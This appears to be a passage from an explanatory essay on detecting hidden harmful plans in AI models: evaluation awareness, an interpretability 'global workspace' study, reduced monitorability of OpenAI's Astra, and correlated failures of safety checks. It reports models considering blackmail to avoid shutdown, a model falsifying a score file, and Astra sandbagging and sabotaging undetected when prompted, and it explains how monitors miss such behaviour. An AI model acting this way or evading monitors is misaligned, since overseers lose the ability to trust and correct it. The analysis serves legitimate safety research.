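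The issue has become more pressing. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, but that there were "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". In June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

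In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that another of its models, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". By September, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Earlier assessments had not led the company to expect what the models did.

### A small space in which to look

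If a harmful plan could be anywhere in a model, researchers would need to understand the whole model to rule one out. This would be much easier if every such plan had to pass through one small, readable place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models have something like this, but not that every plan passes through it.

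The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that most of the brain's activity is unconscious, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where many other processes can read it. The researchers looked for a similar division of labour in language models and took no position on whether the models feel anything.

They read the workspace with a method called the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

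scores = *W* *J* *h*

Here *h* is the internal activity at one layer and one position in the text. *J* is a table of how small changes in *h* affect the last layer's activity at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. *W* is the model's own table for turning the last layer's activity into scores for tokens. A high score for "fake" means activity like this tends to make the model say "fake" at some point, even if it doesn't this time.

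The workspace is small. When a model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at a time. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complicated reasoning.

They applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test where the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" scored highly as it read about the affair, and words such as "survival" and "shutdown" scored highly as it read about the plan. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared.

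The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments related to tests. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180. If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited half of the runs would be about one in 10,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because the runs used only six different prompts. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

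The lens also showed "manipulation" in Claude Opus 4.6's workspace as the model typed false numbers into a file containing a system's performance score. It had been asked to improve the system's score, but edited the file instead. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

All of these inspections found something that was present. Developers could conclude from a clean workspace that a model has no harmful plan only if they knew that no such plan could form outside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim this. It reports that models do many automatic tasks without the workspace, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. Its researchers think that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not need the workspace either. Anthropic says in its summary that the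 workspace is not involved in most of what a language model does. The standard lens also has only one direction for each token, so it may miss an idea that takes several tokens to express.

Training can change what appears in a model's workspace. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its workspace even when nobody interrupted, and its behaviour improved. Removing the directions for those words largely reversed the improvement, so they had helped cause it. But developers who train a model this way should be careful about treating the same words as independent evidence that it is honest.

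### Written reasoning that reveals less

Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler way to look for a plan, and developers already do it on a large scale. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and others called it a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

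*Astra is hard to monitor* describes how OpenAI tested Astra, both without influencing what the model revealed and while encouraging it to evade the monitors. When encouraged, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

A model that can hide its reasoning when told to may never do so on its own. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it asked for evasion. It also stresses that Astra generally breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

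But when a model has become harder to monitor, fewer flags may mean that it misbehaves less or that monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks and monitors catch 80 per cent of these cases, so they flag 1.6 per cent of tasks. If Astra misbehaved just as often but monitors caught only 40 per cent of cases, they would flag 0.8 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so the drop is probably at least partly real. To find out how much, someone would have to measure misbehaviour without relying on what the model writes about it.

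Astra's design has caused a further worry because more of the model's reasoning can take place between one readable token and the next. Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal activity through some of the same layers several times before writing a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

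OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the models' written reasoning. Inspecting internal activity is an obvious candidate if it catches models that other methods miss.

### When methods miss the same models

If behavioural tests on the same 1,000 models also catch 80 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones, 20 harmful and 855 safe models remain. The developer then inspects the internals of all 875 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the remaining safe ones, leaving about 812 safe models.

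| Share of the remaining 20 harmful models that inspection catches | Harmful models left | Chance of harm after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.2% |
| None | 20 | 2.4% |

If the inspection misses exactly the same models as the behavioural tests, a second clean result adds no reassurance. The chance of harm rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent, because the inspection removes some safe models and no harmful ones. An inspection method that catches 80 of the original 100 harmful models could belong in any row of the table, because those 80 might include all of the 20 that passed the behavioural tests, or none of them. Nanda's case for combining both kinds of evidence depends on how many of these 20 the inspection catches.

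Testing a model's behaviour, reading its written reasoning and inspecting its internal activity probably miss some of the same dangers. If a model recognises a test and therefore never forms a harmful plan during it, its behaviour will be good, its written reasoning will be innocent, and its internal activity will contain no plan to detect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* identifies another reason why checks may fail together. The AI models that helped evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family as Opus, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions.

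Sheshadri and colleagues found mixed results. Some models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had then learned from penalties not to confess. With these models, no tool raised the auditor's success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over chatting alone, and tools that examined the models' internals lowered it slightly. But a sparse autoencoder helped the auditor find the bias against regulation, which it almost always missed by chatting alone.

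Researchers could measure how often inspection catches dangers that behavioural tests miss. They could plant harmful behaviours that appear only when a model has reason to think that nobody is testing it, keep the models that pass all the usual behavioural tests, and have auditors inspect them alongside safe models. This would also show how often inspection raises a false alarm. Because the harmful objectives would be planted, a developer would have to allow for a lower catch rate with objectives that arose unintentionally in training.
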